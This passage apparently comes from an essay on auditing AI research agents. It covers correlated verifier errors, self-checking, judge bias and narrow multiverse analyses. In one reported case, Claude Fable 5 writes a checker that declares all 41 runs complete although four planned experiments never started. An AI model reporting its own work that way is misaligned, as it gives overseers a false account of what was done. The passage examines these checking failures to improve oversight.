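Outsiders can run a multiverse analysis on APE's public data and code, but they cannot replay the agent because it has not been released. If the company behind the model withdraws it, nobody will be able to replay the agent. A platform that wants others to audit its work would have to keep the prompt, tools and logs, and run its own replays while the model is available.

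### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Apart from the distribution tests, these methods often rely on an AI system to do the checking. If three verifiers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, all three will miss a given error 0.8 percent of the time, but that rate could be as high as 20 percent if they tend to miss the same errors.

An agent that checks its own work can repeat the original mistake. In a case described by Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments with four methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that program instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

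Separate models can also share weaknesses. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers overlooked 86.2 percent of fabricated claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a language model accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers as a program with fixed rules. The program was more cautious, certifying only 23 percent of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable. An auditor could use the program to confirm numbers and send those it doesn't certify to a person, without treating them as false.

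The count of 114 failures also depends partly on which model graded the papers. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra as the judge, which was also the agent that passed most often. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company, twice as many passed. The companies' agents still ranked in the same order under the second judge, so favouritism is not an obvious explanation for the ranking.

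Multiverse audits have a similar weakness at an earlier stage, when an agent lists the choices. Gao and Xiao found that 150 agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had on similar questions. An agent auditing another agent's paper may leave out the same alternatives the first agent never considered, which would make the result look more robust than it is. Asking an economist to add to the list before anyone runs the specifications would reduce this risk and would take much less human time than checking the finished analysis.
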